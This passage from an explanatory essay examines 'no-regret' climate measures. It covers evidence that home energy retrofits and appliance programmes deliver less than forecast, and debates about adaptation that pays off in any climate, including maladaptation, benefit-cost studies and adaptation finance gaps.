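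The researchers also struggled to give the retrofits away. Their staff made almost 7,000 initial home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls, many of them automated, and raised participation from less than 1 per cent to about 6 per cent. The campaign cost more than $1,000 for each additional retrofit, on top of the cost of the work. Lack of credit can't explain the refusals, because the work was free. Families may have expected little benefit or disliked the paperwork, which included utility bills, proof of earnings and house deeds. The researchers concluded that for home retrofits "there may not be much of an efficiency gap to explain".

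### Why the forecasts were too high

Rebound does not explain the Michigan shortfall. On cold days in 2013, surveyors visited a sample of homes and found that those with retrofits were about 0.6 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers valued the extra warmth at less than $2 a year per family. They attributed more of the shortfall to the software, which had overestimated the homes' gas use before the retrofits by more than 25 per cent and so predicted savings that were too large.

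In *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs*, Christensen, Francisco and colleagues (2021) examined the causes more closely, using records from over 9,800 homes in the Illinois branch of the same programme. They used machine learning, rather than a randomised control group, to predict how much energy each home would have used without the work, based on its characteristics, the weather and the bills of homes still waiting for a retrofit. Energy use fell by about 15 per cent, against a forecast of 29 per cent, so about half the promised savings appeared.

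Errors in the forecasting model accounted for up to 41 per cent of the shortfall, mostly because it overestimated the benefit of wall insulation. If every contractor's workmanship had matched that of the best 5 per cent, the shortfall would have been up to 43 per cent smaller. Rebound explained at most about 6 per cent. These figures are upper limits and the causes can overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

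Both main causes of the shortfall can be corrected, unlike the time a family spends clearing its loft. The forecasting model did not use energy bills, which would have shown how much energy a home was using. Christensen and colleagues also point out that the programme's own evaluators had been reporting shortfalls since the 1990s. In 2013 the programme introduced stricter standards and required a certified inspector to check every job.

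### Appliances in Mexico and upgrades in schools

Replacing an appliance takes less skill than insulating a wall, but the savings can still fall short. From 2009 to 2012, a Mexican programme helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient models. *Cash for Coolers* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2014) evaluated the programme using the electricity bills of the country's residential customers. Households with new refrigerators used 8 per cent less electricity, about a quarter of the predicted saving. Households with new air conditioners used more electricity than before.

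That increase is consistent with a strong rebound. A family that used to ration its cooling may run its air conditioner for longer once it costs less to run, whereas a family in Michigan that already heats its home every winter has less reason to change its habits. In an earlier version of their paper, Davis and colleagues called the programme an expensive way to reduce the costs that electricity use imposes on others. Families may still have gained a good deal of comfort on hot evenings, which an electricity bill doesn't measure.

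The Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC) reviewed nine evaluations from the United States and Mexico in *Energy Efficiency Delivers Lower than Expected Savings*. Even the most favourable found only 63 per cent of the expected savings. The review also drew on research by Burlig and colleagues into efficiency upgrades in California schools, so the shortfall isn't confined to homes. EPIC blames much of the shortfall on optimistic engineering models and wants governments to measure results throughout a programme, so that they can stop paying for upgrades that don't work.

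### What a shortfall does to the cost of a tonne

A shortfall in savings disproportionately raises the cost of cutting emissions. As an illustration, if the $1,000 retrofit discussed earlier delivered only a third of the predicted savings, the family would save $40 a year instead of $120. Over 15 years, at a 5 per cent discount rate, those savings would be worth about $415, leaving a net cost of $585. The retrofit would also prevent 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide instead of 7.5. The cost would therefore be about +$234 a tonne, compared with -$33 in the original calculation.

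The table applies the results of four American programmes to the same hypothetical retrofit. The shares for Wisconsin and Massachusetts come from Christensen and colleagues. A utility sponsored the work in Wisconsin, and the Massachusetts figure covers insulation and air sealing. The costs are illustrative and are not what the programmes spent.

| Source of the savings rate | Share of forecast savings | Illustrative cost per tonne |
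|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 100% | -$33 |
| Massachusetts | 73% | $17 |
| Wisconsin | 58% | $64 |
| Illinois | 51% | $95 |
| Michigan | 30% | $278 |

A measure with a higher projected profit than this retrofit could fall further short of its projected savings and still make money. If a $1,000 measure was expected to save $3,000 and saved half that, the buyer would still gain $500. The trials therefore most weaken the case for measures that were projected to be only slightly profitable. Those with the highest projected profits may still be worth taking.

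### Where efficiency has a better record

Some savings have matched their forecasts, including those at Dow Chemical's Louisiana division. Dow's staff worked with the equipment every day and chose projects with very high expected returns, whereas home auditors usually visit a house they have never seen before. Fowlie and colleagues add that home efficiency contracts generally carry no penalty for failing to deliver the promised savings.

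Results also varied within the programmes. In Illinois, furnace replacements may have saved slightly more than the software predicted. Energy-related benefits exceeded costs in about 42 per cent of the homes, even though the average saving was half the forecast. These benefits included $40 for each ton of carbon dioxide avoided, so fewer homes might pass a strict no-regret test. Still, a government that used past results to select homes and contractors could expect to do better than the average.

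Supporters of efficiency can also point to standards for appliances and vehicles. When a government sets a minimum standard, manufacturers redesign the product, and every later buyer gets the improvement without hiring a contractor or filling in a form. This avoids many of the transaction costs and most of the problems with workmanship. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises countries on energy, reports in *State of Energy Policy 2026* that more than 130 countries now have efficiency or fuel-switching rules. New cars have become 30 per cent more efficient since 2005, and new air conditioners 45 per cent.

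Standards may have caused much of that progress, but fuel prices and competition also encourage efficiency. Nor does a more efficient product guarantee a lower bill, as the Mexican air conditioners showed. Christensen and colleagues, citing research by Arik Levinson, include building codes among the policies whose savings forecasters have overestimated. Jaccard accepts that stricter regulations helped to reduce electricity demand in North America, but he notes that people had to buy the efficient models whether or not they were profitable. A standard that lowers energy use is therefore a no-regret measure only if its benefits cover any increase in the product's price and any loss of quality.

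Better health could justify retrofits that cost more than they save in energy. The US Department of Energy estimated that preventing deaths was worth nearly $5,000 for a typical retrofit under the Weatherization Assistance Program. If that is right, it reverses the result in Michigan, where the average retrofit cost about $1,700 more than it saved the family in energy. But the estimate relied on a survey that asked whether anyone in the household had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot. The department's analysts then used a series of assumptions to convert the answers into deaths prevented.

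Fowlie and colleagues rejected the department's estimate of the health benefits as unrealistic. They had found little change in indoor temperature, and they noted that the department had left out the harm from the higher levels of radon and formaldehyde that its own researchers had measured in retrofitted homes. Their criticism weakens the evidence for a large health benefit, but they did not measure residents' health, so it does not show that there is no benefit. A trial that tracked illness as well as energy bills would be a better test.

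### Progress towards the COP28 goal

Governments still rely heavily on energy efficiency. At COP28, the 2023 UN climate conference in Dubai, nearly 200 of them agreed to work together to double the global rate of efficiency improvement by 2030, in practice to 4 per cent a year. Improvement is usually measured by the fall in primary energy intensity, the energy the world uses per unit of economic output. The IEA's 2025 efficiency report put the average improvement at around 2 per cent a year from 2010 to 2019 and 1.3 per cent since then.

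Meeting the target would make a large difference to total energy use. If the world economy grows by 3 per cent a year and energy intensity improves by 1.3 per cent, energy use rises by about 1.7 per cent a year. With a 4 per cent improvement, energy use falls by about 1 per cent a year.

In the latest edition, *Energy Efficiency 2026*, the IEA expects an improvement of almost 3 per cent in 2026, up from about 2 per cent in 2025, according to an Italian press report, Rinnovabili's *Efficienza energetica 2026*. The agency also expects investment in efficiency and electrification to reach $790 billion, 42 per cent more than in 2020 after inflation.

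Part of the 2026 improvement in energy intensity comes from hardship. The war between the United States and Iran partly closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil and gas, and fuel became scarce and expensive. When people cancel journeys because they can't afford petrol, energy intensity falls, but they lose the benefit of travelling. Rinnovabili reports that the IEA does not regard all of the improvement as a real gain in efficiency. Infobae's *La eficiencia energética se acelera este año* (2026) reports that about 120 countries have taken steps to save energy during the crisis, but only a little over 30 have introduced long-term policies.

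The rate of improvement also rose in 2022, to about 2.5 per cent, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up fuel prices. Both increases fit Jaccard's view that large gains in efficiency depend on expensive energy. Some of the latest gain may disappear if fuel becomes cheap again, but better insulation and electric cars will keep saving energy for years.

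## The case for adaptation that helps in any climate

Past emissions have already committed the world to some further warming. The UK Climate Impacts Programme (UKCIP), which helped British organisations prepare for climate change, explained in *Identifying adaptation options* (2006) that the climate would go on changing until about the 2030s or 2040s whatever governments did about emissions. Interest in adaptation grew around 2006, especially in local government. In *Designing Climate Change Adaptation Policies*, the French economists Hallegatte, Lecocq and de Perthuis (2011) attributed its earlier neglect partly to fears that it would distract from cutting emissions, and partly to the difficulty of knowing which climate to prepare for.

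### Planning without a reliable forecast

Climate models disagree about how much rain an engineer should plan for when deciding how large a dam to build in Ghana. *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues, 2012) compared two models. In one, annual rainfall rises by 20 per cent by the end of the century, and in the other it falls by 30 per cent. Over India, half the models of the time predicted more rain and half predicted less, so their average showed no change. Finer regional models don't settle such disagreements, because they only add detail to each global model's forecast.

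In its special report on extreme weather, published in full in 2012, the IPCC found that even the direction of change in some extremes was uncertain for the next two or three decades. Nobody could reliably project changes for a single river catchment. The Climate and Development Knowledge Network (CDKN) noted in *SREX Key Messages* (2011), its summary of the findings, that uncertainty is particularly high at the local level, where people make many decisions about risk.

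The effects of those decisions last a long time, because a dam may stand for 200 years and a building for 150. In *Adaptation, Uncertainty, and Climate Change* (2010), Stéphane Hallegatte compared two models' forecasts for Paris in 2070. In one, the city had a climate like that of Córdoba in southern Spain, and in the other, a climate closer to that of Bordeaux. He pointed out that a building for Córdoba is no harder or more expensive to design than one for Paris, but that a building that copes with both climates is much harder to design.

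Many places also cope badly with the weather they already have, a problem known as the adaptation deficit. CDKN's *Ten key messages of the IPCC Special Report on Extreme Events* describes many countries as poorly adapted to current extremes, "let alone those projected for the future". Suppose a town loses $10 million a year to floods, and better drains costing $2 million a year would reduce the loss to $4 million. The drains would save the town a net $4 million a year even if the climate did not change. It can start on them without waiting for a forecast, as Kellogg and Schware argued in 1981.

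An adaptation deficit, like the energy efficiency gap, raises the question of why people haven't already made the improvement. Hallegatte thought many options for protecting Mumbai from floods were no-regret measures, and asked whether the city had neglected them because of poor access to capital, divided institutions or the weak political position of the people most at risk. About half of Mumbai's residents lived in slums.

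### How the test changes

Planners consider a drain or a sea wall no-regret if it is worth its cost in every plausible climate, including an unchanged one. Unlike the no-regret test for an emission cut, which leaves out the climate damage the cut avoids, this test has to count the weather damage prevented, because preventing it is the reason for building a drain or a sea wall.

Adaptation measures face a harder test than emission cuts in one respect. An emission cut that is worth its cost even if climate change is not dangerous is also worth it if climate change is dangerous, but a change in the climate can make an adaptation measure less valuable. A reservoir that is worth its cost at today's rainfall may stand half empty if rainfall drops by 30 per cent. An adaptation measure therefore passes only if its value is at least equal to its cost in every plausible climate, including an unchanged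 one.

To illustrate the problem, Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues invented three plans for a forested river valley that needs flood control and irrigation. They rated each plan with plus and minus signs, which the table shows as numbers.

| Plan | Conditions as in the past | Heavier rain, more logging | Less rain | Less rain, more tree planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One medium-sized dam | 4 | -2 | 2 | 1 |
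| Two smaller dams, some forest management | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| One small dam, ponds and extensive forest management | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The medium-sized dam is the best plan if conditions stay as they were, but it does harm if heavier rain brings erosion, silt and floods. The other two plans do some good in every case. To choose, planners have to judge how likely each case is or how much they fear the worst one.

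People who use this test don't have to agree on how likely each climate is, but they do have to agree on which climates are plausible. Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues advised planners to consider climates outside the range of the models, since all models rest on the same knowledge and may share an error. For example, every estimate of sea level rise in the IPCC's 2007 report misrepresented the behaviour of ice. But fewer measures pass the test as planners include more climates.

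Designing for the wrong climate sometimes costs little. Nassopoulos, Dumas and Hallegatte (2012), in *Adaptation to an uncertain climate change*, estimated that such errors would cost a reservoir between 0.3 and 2.8 per cent of its net present value, depending on the site. They still recommended looking for designs that reduce the cost of errors and considering water conservation as an alternative to reservoirs.

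### Differing definitions

UKCIP defined no-regret options as those "whose socio-economic benefits exceed their costs whatever the extent of future climate change". Read strictly, this excludes a reservoir whose benefits exceed its costs only at today's rainfall. The Canadian report *Degrees of Change* defines no-regret options as those that reduce risks from the current climate, so the same reservoir could qualify. Hallegatte, Lecocq and de Perthuis separated the two conditions, calling a measure no-regret if its co-benefits alone justify it and robust if it is beneficial in every case.

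The meaning of "low-regret" varies even more. UKCIP used it for options that cost relatively little and bring most of their benefits only if the climate changes as projected. The IPCC's 2012 report, as quoted by Dialogue Earth, used "low regrets" for measures that "make sense under a range of future climates". This definition is closer to UKCIP's no-regret option, though "make sense" is vaguer than a comparison of costs and benefits. The IPCC's examples included disaster warnings, land-use planning, building codes, and improvements to drainage, water supplies and health surveillance. The report found high agreement among experts but only medium evidence.

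In the summary of *Decision-Making Options for Managing Risk*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2022 assessment, New, Reckien and colleagues used the terms "no regrets" and "low regrets" without defining either. They had medium confidence that looking for "no regrets" options is a useful starting point when uncertainty is deep. They also recommended that sectors such as water and farming agree on "low regrets" options together, so that one sector's plans don't limit another's.

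Even with a definition, deciding which measures qualify can be hard. UKCIP classed avoiding flood plains when choosing a building site as no-regret, but restricting development in flood-prone areas as low-regret, possibly because a builder with several sites to choose from gives up little by picking one outside the flood plain, whereas a general restriction reduces the value of other people's land.

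### Hallegatte's five strategies

*Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (Hallegatte, 2009) lists five ways of coping with an uncertain climate, and no-regret measures are one of them. The table lists all five, with examples from Hallegatte's later work.

| Strategy | How it helps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | It pays even if the climate doesn't change | Repairing leaks in water pipes |
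| Reversible | Planners can undo it when they learn more | Refusing permission to build on land that may flood |
| Safety margin | It adds cheap spare capacity at the start | Drainage in Copenhagen |
| Soft | It relies on institutions or finance instead of construction | Warnings, evacuation and insurance in place of a sea wall |
| Shorter horizon | The climate has less time to change before the next decision | Shorter-lived houses in hurricane-prone areas |

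Except for no-regret measures, these strategies may involve some loss if the climate stays as it is. A town that bans building near a river loses the use of that land, but it can quickly lift the ban if the land proves safe, whereas it could not easily remove houses once they were built. A safety margin also costs money. The Highways Agency, which ran England's main roads, told engineers to design drains for rainstorms 20 per cent heavier than the usual standard. If storms don't get heavier, some of that capacity will go to waste.

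The categories overlap. An early warning system, for example, is soft, easy to revise and often worthwhile today. A strategy can also create new risks. A house built for a short life may be flimsy and dangerous in a hurricane, and Hallegatte asked whether houses in hurricane-prone areas should be built strongly instead.

### Warnings, leaks, drains and building codes

Early warning systems help people prepare for storms that already occur. In Bangladesh, a pilot project set up warnings of flash floods, thunderstorms and droughts in four districts, and provided weather information that farmers can use in an ordinary season. Warnings can also protect people from dangers unrelated to the climate. Hallegatte, Lecocq and de Perthuis thought a warning system would probably have saved many lives in the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, but governments set one up only afterwards. Forecasters can adjust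 a system every year as they learn more, so it doesn't depend on one prediction of the future climate.

Repairing leaks saves water in both wet and dry climates. Suppose a water company spends $10 million on repairs that save $1 million a year in pumping and treatment for 20 years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the savings are worth about $12.5 million, so the repairs pay for themselves at today's rainfall. Each litre saved would be worth more in a drier climate, and the company would still save on pumping and treatment in a wetter one. Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues described controlling leaks as almost always a very good investment. The smallest leaks, though, may cost more to find than the lost water is worth.

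Drainage maintenance helps in any climate for a similar reason. When a city clears silt and rubbish from its drains, it recovers capacity it has already paid for and reduces flooding in today's storms. The work becomes more valuable if storms get heavier, and the city can do it less often if they get lighter. Larger drains are harder to justify on these grounds because much of their benefit may depend on heavier rain. UKCIP classed extra drainage capacity in new developments as low-regret.

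Building codes are a less certain case. Hallegatte listed better building standards as a no-regret strategy, but his example of Paris shows how they could fail that test. If Paris retrofits its buildings and tightens its codes, and its climate becomes like Córdoba's, it will have limited the harm and avoided lock-in, in which a choice made now makes a better one expensive or impossible later. Here, lock-in would mean relying on air conditioning throughout the city and still having to make expensive changes to buildings.

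If Paris ends up with the climate of Bordeaux, however, air conditioning for the most vulnerable residents would have been enough, and the city will have wasted some of its money. Hallegatte also noted that stricter building codes lower energy use but raise construction costs and rents. As with appliance standards, the benefits have to cover those costs, though here the benefits include protection from today's weather. Some rules can meet that condition more easily than others. Putting electrical controls above the likely flood level, one of UKCIP's examples, adds little to the cost of a new house.

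### What the benefit-cost studies counted

In *Adapt Now* (2019), the Global Commission on Adaptation, led by Ban Ki-moon, Bill Gates and Kristalina Georgieva, estimated that investing $1.8 trillion worldwide between 2020 and 2030 could produce $7.1 trillion in net benefits. Benefit-cost ratios ranged from 2:1 to 10:1, and some were higher. These figures cover five areas of investment rather than adaptation in general: early warning systems, resilient infrastructure, dryland farming, mangrove protection and water resources.

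In Devex's *Climate adaptation is expensive. Inaction will cost more, report finds*, Manish Bapna of the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation in Washington, asked why adaptation wasn't happening if the economics were so attractive. He suggested that people didn't realise how severe the risk was or didn't know how to respond. But a measure that pays for itself in today's weather should attract support even from people who underestimate future risks. The obstacles Hallegatte suggested in Mumbai better explain why such measures are neglected.

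A later WRI study of individual projects, *Strengthening the Investment Case for Climate Adaptation* (Brandon, Kratzer and colleagues, 2025), examined 320 investments in 12 countries, totaling $133 billion. The projects were expected to produce $1.4 trillion in benefits over ten years, or more than $10.50 for every dollar spent. These benefits included avoided losses, economic gains such as higher crop yields, and social and environmental benefits such as better health.

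WRI reported that over 65 per cent of the benefits with a money value were unrelated to expected climate shocks. If that share applies to the $1.4 trillion, the projects would return about $6.80 for each dollar without preventing any disaster losses. This is a stricter test than assuming an unchanged climate, because some towns would still flood in that climate and the projects would still prevent some losses. An earlier WRI study by Heubaum, Brandon and colleagues (2022), *The Triple Dividend of Building Climate Resilience*, also found that the benefits available without a disaster were often larger than the avoided losses.

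A strict no-regret calculation would leave out some of the benefits WRI describes. For instance, WRI values a Colombian forest project's emission cuts at $1.45 billion, its avoided losses at $1.2 billion, and its other social and environmental benefits at $31 million. The emission cuts are valuable because they limit climate change, so the calculation would exclude more than half of the project's estimated benefits.

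The selection of projects probably raises the estimated returns too. Brandon and colleagues took them from investments that development banks and climate funds had approved between 2014 and 2024. Lenders have little reason to approve proposals with poor expected returns, so we can't infer from these projects what an average proposal would earn. But only 8 per cent of the appraisals put a money value on the full range of benefits, which led WRI to think the true returns were higher. That is possible, but only if the benefits the appraisals did count turn out as forecast.

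WRI also reports an average return of 27 per cent, with sector averages ranging from 19 per cent for water to 78 per cent for health. That average is hard to reconcile with a return of $10.50 for every dollar invested. A project that earned 27 per cent a year in equal payments over ten years would bring in only about $3 per dollar. Both figures could be right if a few large projects were exceptionally profitable or if most benefits arrived late, but the typical project might then return much less than $10.50.

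The difference matters if adaptation projects fall as far short of their forecasts as the home retrofits in Michigan, which delivered about 30 per cent of the expected energy savings. A project forecast to return $10.50 per dollar would still return $3.15, but one forecast to return $3 would return only 90 cents and lose money. The WRI figures are forecasts, and the institute has called for more evidence on what the projects achieve in practice.

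## Whether preparing for today's weather prepares for a changed climate

Advocates of no-regret adaptation usually assume that a town which copes well with today's floods and droughts will cope better with those of a warmer climate. *The dynamics of vulnerability* (Dilling, Daly and colleagues, 2015), a review of research on natural hazards and adaptation, argued that this is sometimes wrong. Lisa Dilling, an environmental policy researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, and her co-authors agreed that measures against present weather help people cope with it. But they thought such measures may not be enough for climate change, and can make people more vulnerable to a later flood or drought.

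Dilling and colleagues surveyed more than 150 works, according to *Adaptation Policy* (2015), a Nature Climate Change news item about the research. They counted a policy as no-regret if people considered it worthwhile for reasons other than climate change. The UK Climate Impacts Programme's test is stricter because it covers every future climate, so some of the policies they criticised might have failed it.

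### How protection now can raise vulnerability later

Flood defences are the best-known example. When a town builds a levee, the land behind it looks safe and people build houses there. Suppose a river floods 1,000 homes once every 20 years and does $100,000 of damage to each, an average loss of $5 million a year. A levee that only a once-a-century flood can overtop reduces the average to $1 million. If the number of homes behind it then grows to 5,000, the average loss returns to $5 million a year, and the rare flood does $500 million of damage instead of $100 million. A planner who counted only the original homes would have expected the levee to cut flood losses by 80 per cent. The levee may still be worth having, since the new residents presumably gain something from living there.

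A levee also makes other kinds of adaptation less likely. *Extreme Events as Pacemaker of Adaptation to Climate Change*, by Travis, one of Dilling's co-authors, describes how communities can fall into this trap after a disaster by building higher levees when they could have moved off the flood plain.

Saving water can make a later drought harder to manage. In a city where people water their lawns, the water supplier can get through a drought by banning lawn watering. If residents have already replaced their lawns with gravel, the supplier no longer has that easy way to cut demand. Researchers call this demand hardening.

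Suppose a million residents each use 150 gallons a day, including 50 on their lawns, and a drought reduces the city's supply to 110 million gallons a day. A lawn-watering ban cuts demand from 150 million gallons to 100 million, which is enough. If the residents give up their lawns permanently, the city can manage the same drought without a ban. But if the city uses the saved water to supply 500,000 newcomers, demand returns to 150 million gallons, and the same drought leaves each person with about 73 of the 100 gallons they use each day for washing, cooking and everything else.

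Some measures move a risk elsewhere. When Austin, Texas, restricted lawn watering during a drought, some homeowners drilled wells, according to *The role of adaptive capacity in incremental and transformative adaptation* (Dilling, Daly and colleagues, 2023). They could do this because Texas law gives landowners a largely unlimited right to the water beneath their property. In some areas total water use did not fall. The wells shifted demand to the aquifer, possibly draining it faster than rain could refill it, and neighbours who couldn't afford a well resented the drilling. In Ghana, according to *Nature Climate Change*, people whose farming and fishing were at risk from climate change began making charcoal to earn extra money. This degraded the forest and put their communities at greater risk in the long term.

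People who are used to variable weather may also be slow to notice a lasting change. Travis cites research on declining fisheries, where a good year can give fishers enough hope to stay in the business. A farmer who has survived several droughts might similarly mistake a permanently drier climate for another drought. Dilling, Daly and colleagues listed this among six reasons why adapting to present variability may not prepare people for climate change, in *The Dynamics of Vulnerability and Implications for Climate Change Adaptation*. They suggested that planners, at least in rich countries, should stop looking for "no regrets" and weigh trade-offs instead.

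Defenders of the no-regret test can rightly reply that, by the strict definition, a levee that draws houses onto a flood plain was never a no-regret measure if its full costs exceed its benefits. But to apply that definition in advance, a planner has to predict where people will build, how fast the city will grow and whether homeowners will drill wells. These predictions may be as hard to make as the rainfall forecasts that the test was meant to avoid.

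Travis complained that advice to fix the adaptation deficit first doesn't explain why the deficit exists. He also questioned spending more to suit present conditions if they will soon change in unknown ways. The second objection matters more for a dam than for a flood warning system, which is easy to revise.

### Evidence from American water suppliers

For *Drought in urban water systems*, Dilling, Daly and colleagues looked for these side effects in 19 American cities that had been through droughts, interviewing one person from each city's water supplier. Interviewees in 15 cities mentioned lower water use as a sign of success. Nearly all who had acted during a recent drought thought they had succeeded in reducing water use.

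Five of the 19 brought up demand hardening, and they disagreed about its importance. One, who worked in a city with little outdoor watering and efficient hotels, thought cutting water use by more than 20 per cent would require difficult changes in behaviour and hurt businesses. Another thought demand had hardened but wasn't worried, because the city relied on several secure sources of water. None of the 19 wanted to reverse the conservation policies.

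The 2023 study examined Austin, Las Vegas and Tampa Bay in more depth, using 52 interviews from 2012 and 2013. Interviewees in all three places thought their suppliers had met their goals during drought. In the Las Vegas area, daily water use per person fell from 320 gallons to about 222. But the suppliers earned much of their income from water sales, so their income fell while most of their costs did not. The loss made it harder to maintain pipes, keep staff and build new supplies, all of which would help in a later drought. When suppliers raised prices to recover the money, customers felt punished for saving water.

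Tampa Bay had also reduced its dependence on groundwater by adding reservoirs and a desalination plant. This gave it more ways to cope with a shortage and took pressure off the aquifer. But reservoirs depend more on each year's rain than the aquifer does, so the region became newly vulnerable to dry seasons. The interviewees still regarded the change as an improvement.

These studies confirm that drought measures have side effects, but provide little evidence that the harm outweighs the benefits. Many interviewees were judging their own organisations, which may have made them generous. They were also describing temporary droughts. A permanent loss of supply would be a harder test, and demand hardening might matter more.

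### Advice that few writers questioned

Dilling's criticism was unusual. In *Climate adaptation heuristics and the science/policy divide*, Preston, Mustelin and Maloney (2013) studied eight rules of thumb found in writing about climate adaptation, including the advice to begin with no-regret measures. They searched Google Scholar for journal articles, theses, books and reports from 2003 to 2012 that contained phrases expressing each rule. They then judged whether the passage around each phrase endorsed the rule, criticised it or did neither.

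A search for no-regret language, including "low regrets" and "win-win", found 108 documents. Of the 74 that took a side, 71 (96 per cent) endorsed the advice and 3 criticised it. The other 34 took no clear position, did not concern climate adaptation or turned up by mistake.

Most of the other rules drew almost as little criticism, so writers were not especially lenient towards no-regret measures. For seven of the eight, no more than 8 per cent of the documents were critical. The exception was the belief that planned adaptation is better than reacting to events, which about a fifth of the documents endorsed and another fifth criticised.

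The method may exaggerate the agreement. Preston and colleagues developed their search phrases from passages that illustrated each rule, so they were likely to find writers who believed it. A writer who praised no-regret measures in one sentence might have qualified the praise a page later. The advice may also be popular because it is good. The count is better evidence that writers seldom examined the advice in print than that the advice is wrong.

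Preston and colleagues doubted that many measures are free of regret for everyone, because money spent on drains can't be spent on something else, and people disagree about which is worth more. They also thought no-regret measures are cautious by nature and would soon reach their limits, especially if the world fails to cut its emissions. Governments would then need to follow them quickly with more ambitious measures, which carry more political risk.

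Preston and colleagues worried that governments wouldn't do this because of single action bias, the tendency to lose interest in a danger after taking one step against it. For example, a family that has moved its fuse box above the flood level may stop thinking about moving house. They cited earlier work on this bias but did not test whether it affects adaptation. They still encouraged planners to take no-regret measures, as long as the planners also identified the next steps.

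### Degrees of maladaptation

Maladaptation is adaptation that leaves people more exposed to climate harm, now or later. It differs from adaptation that merely fails. A sea wall that makes no difference only wastes the town's money, but one that stops sand from reaching the next beach, so that the neighbouring village erodes, is maladaptive.

*Navigating the continuum between adaptation and maladaptation* (Reckien, Magnan and colleagues, 2023) places measures on a scale instead of sorting them into good and bad, because a measure can help one group and harm another. It scores 24 kinds of adaptation from 1 to 4, with 2 as neutral. Each score is the average of up to six criteria: effects on ecosystems, on greenhouse gas emissions, on poor people, on women and girls and on marginalised ethnic groups, and the potential to change wider society. The scores varied widely, as a selection of the results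 shows.

| Option | Average score |
|---|---|
| Changing diets and wasting less food | 3.2 |
| Restoring nature | 2.8 |
| Social safety nets | 2.8 |
| Building codes | 2.5 |
| Disaster warnings | 2.0 |
| Managing water demand | 2.0 |
| Insurance | 1.4 |
| Hard coastal protection, such as sea walls | 1.0 |

The average across all 24 was 2.3, so adaptation had done slightly more good than harm by these criteria. Hard coastal protection did worst because it often damages ecosystems, adds to emissions and protects wealthy places first. Colombia, for instance, has 1,484 hard structures along its coast, mostly to protect tourist areas, and they have caused substantial erosion.

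Disaster warnings and better water management, which advocates often recommend as no-regret measures, score no better than neutral. But the scoring system works against them. Reckien and colleagues treat small, gradual change as the negative end of the criterion for changing society, so a measure loses marks for being modest. A measure that scored 3 on the other five criteria and 1 on this one would average 2.7. None of the criteria directly counts lives saved, though saving lives is the main purpose of a disaster warning. A measure can therefore score low on this scale and still be well worth its cost.

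The averages also hide differences between places. Reckien and colleagues mention sea defences that helped low-income communities, even though the category as a whole received the lowest possible score. They weighted every criterion equally and left missing information out of the averages. Evidence was often missing on emissions and on effects on disadvantaged groups.

### What adaptation has achieved

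Reckien and colleagues took their cases from the Global Adaptation Mapping Initiative, a collection of 2,032 research articles on adaptation around the world. They also summarise the IPCC's 2022 assessment, which found that adaptation was increasing in every region and bringing many benefits. But the IPCC thought there was too little of it, and that it did not systematically address why people are exposed and vulnerable.

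Governments know much more about what they have done than about whether it worked. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* examined what countries had reported about more than 1,600 adaptation actions. According to The New Indian Express' *World ‘running empty’ on climate finance promise*, nearly three-quarters of the information concerned direct outputs such as training and risk assessments, while only 16 per cent covered outcomes and 12 per cent covered effects on resilience. A government that trains 500 officials to plan for floods may report the training without any evidence that floods now do less damage. Records like these make it hard to check whether adaptation projects deliver the benefits that lenders forecast.

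Research on particular sectors has gaps too. Dilling and colleagues wrote that the evidence on how water suppliers in rich cities can adapt was growing but still limited, citing the 2021 global stocktake by Berrang-Ford and colleagues.

Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, said in a statement carried by allAfrica that the world was not ready even for the current climate. UNEP's 2026 report, *Ready? Not*, estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035 to adapt, before allowing for inflation. Rich countries provided between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion of public money in 2024, about a tenth of that, according to Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026). Developing countries' own governments spend an estimated $50 billion a year, according to Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered*. Together,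 this spending covers roughly a quarter of the need. If rich countries tripled their contribution by 2035, as governments proposed at the COP30 climate conference, it would meet only 20 to 29 per cent of the need after inflation.

When money is this scarce, a government has good reason to begin with measures whose benefits exceed their costs. But even a good no-regret measure may need a grant, because its benefits may not include any cash. A flood warning system saves lives but earns nothing with which to repay a loan, and loans made up 55 per cent of the adaptation finance that developing countries received in 2024.

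UNEP also examined 111 investments by 13 funds and facilities and found that only 15 had a strong adaptation rationale. In another 75, resilience was a secondary benefit, and 21 had no direct focus on adaptation. A road or clinic that is worth building anyway and also makes people somewhat safer fits the no-regret idea well. But its sponsors might have built it without climate money, and if resilience was secondary, they may not have designed it for the climate it will face.

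### Choosing between a small measure and a large one

A small measure can be worth its cost and still be the wrong choice. Suppose a coastal town can improve its drains or build a large flood barrier. The table shows the net benefit of each in millions of dollars.

| Measure | No climate change | Moderate change | Severe change | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better drains | +2 | +8 | +15 | about 8 |
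| Flood barrier | -80 | -10 | +200 | about 37 |

The drains pass the no-regret test because they bring a net gain in every case, while the barrier fails because it loses money in two of the three. Yet if the three climates are equally likely, the barrier is worth more than four times as much on average. The barrier is also the better choice under the minimax-regret rule, because its largest possible regret is smaller. The town would end up 185 worse off with the drains than with the barrier if the change is severe, but only 82 worse off with the barrier than with the drains if the climate doesn't change.

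If the other two climates are equally likely, the barrier does better on average than the drains when the probability of severe change is above about 21 per cent. Two people who put that probability at 10 and 30 per cent will therefore disagree about the barrier, though both can support the drains. The no-regret test lets them choose the drains without settling the disagreement, but the second person then gives up the option that, by their own estimate, does better on average.

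The figures are invented and rest on several assumptions that favor the barrier. The barrier's benefit in the severe case is very large. Taking the average assumes that the town cares equally about every dollar gained or lost, but a poor town might not survive a loss of 80. The example includes only three climates, although a still more severe change might overwhelm the barrier. Most importantly, the town has to choose now and can't change its choice later.

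### Adaptation pathways

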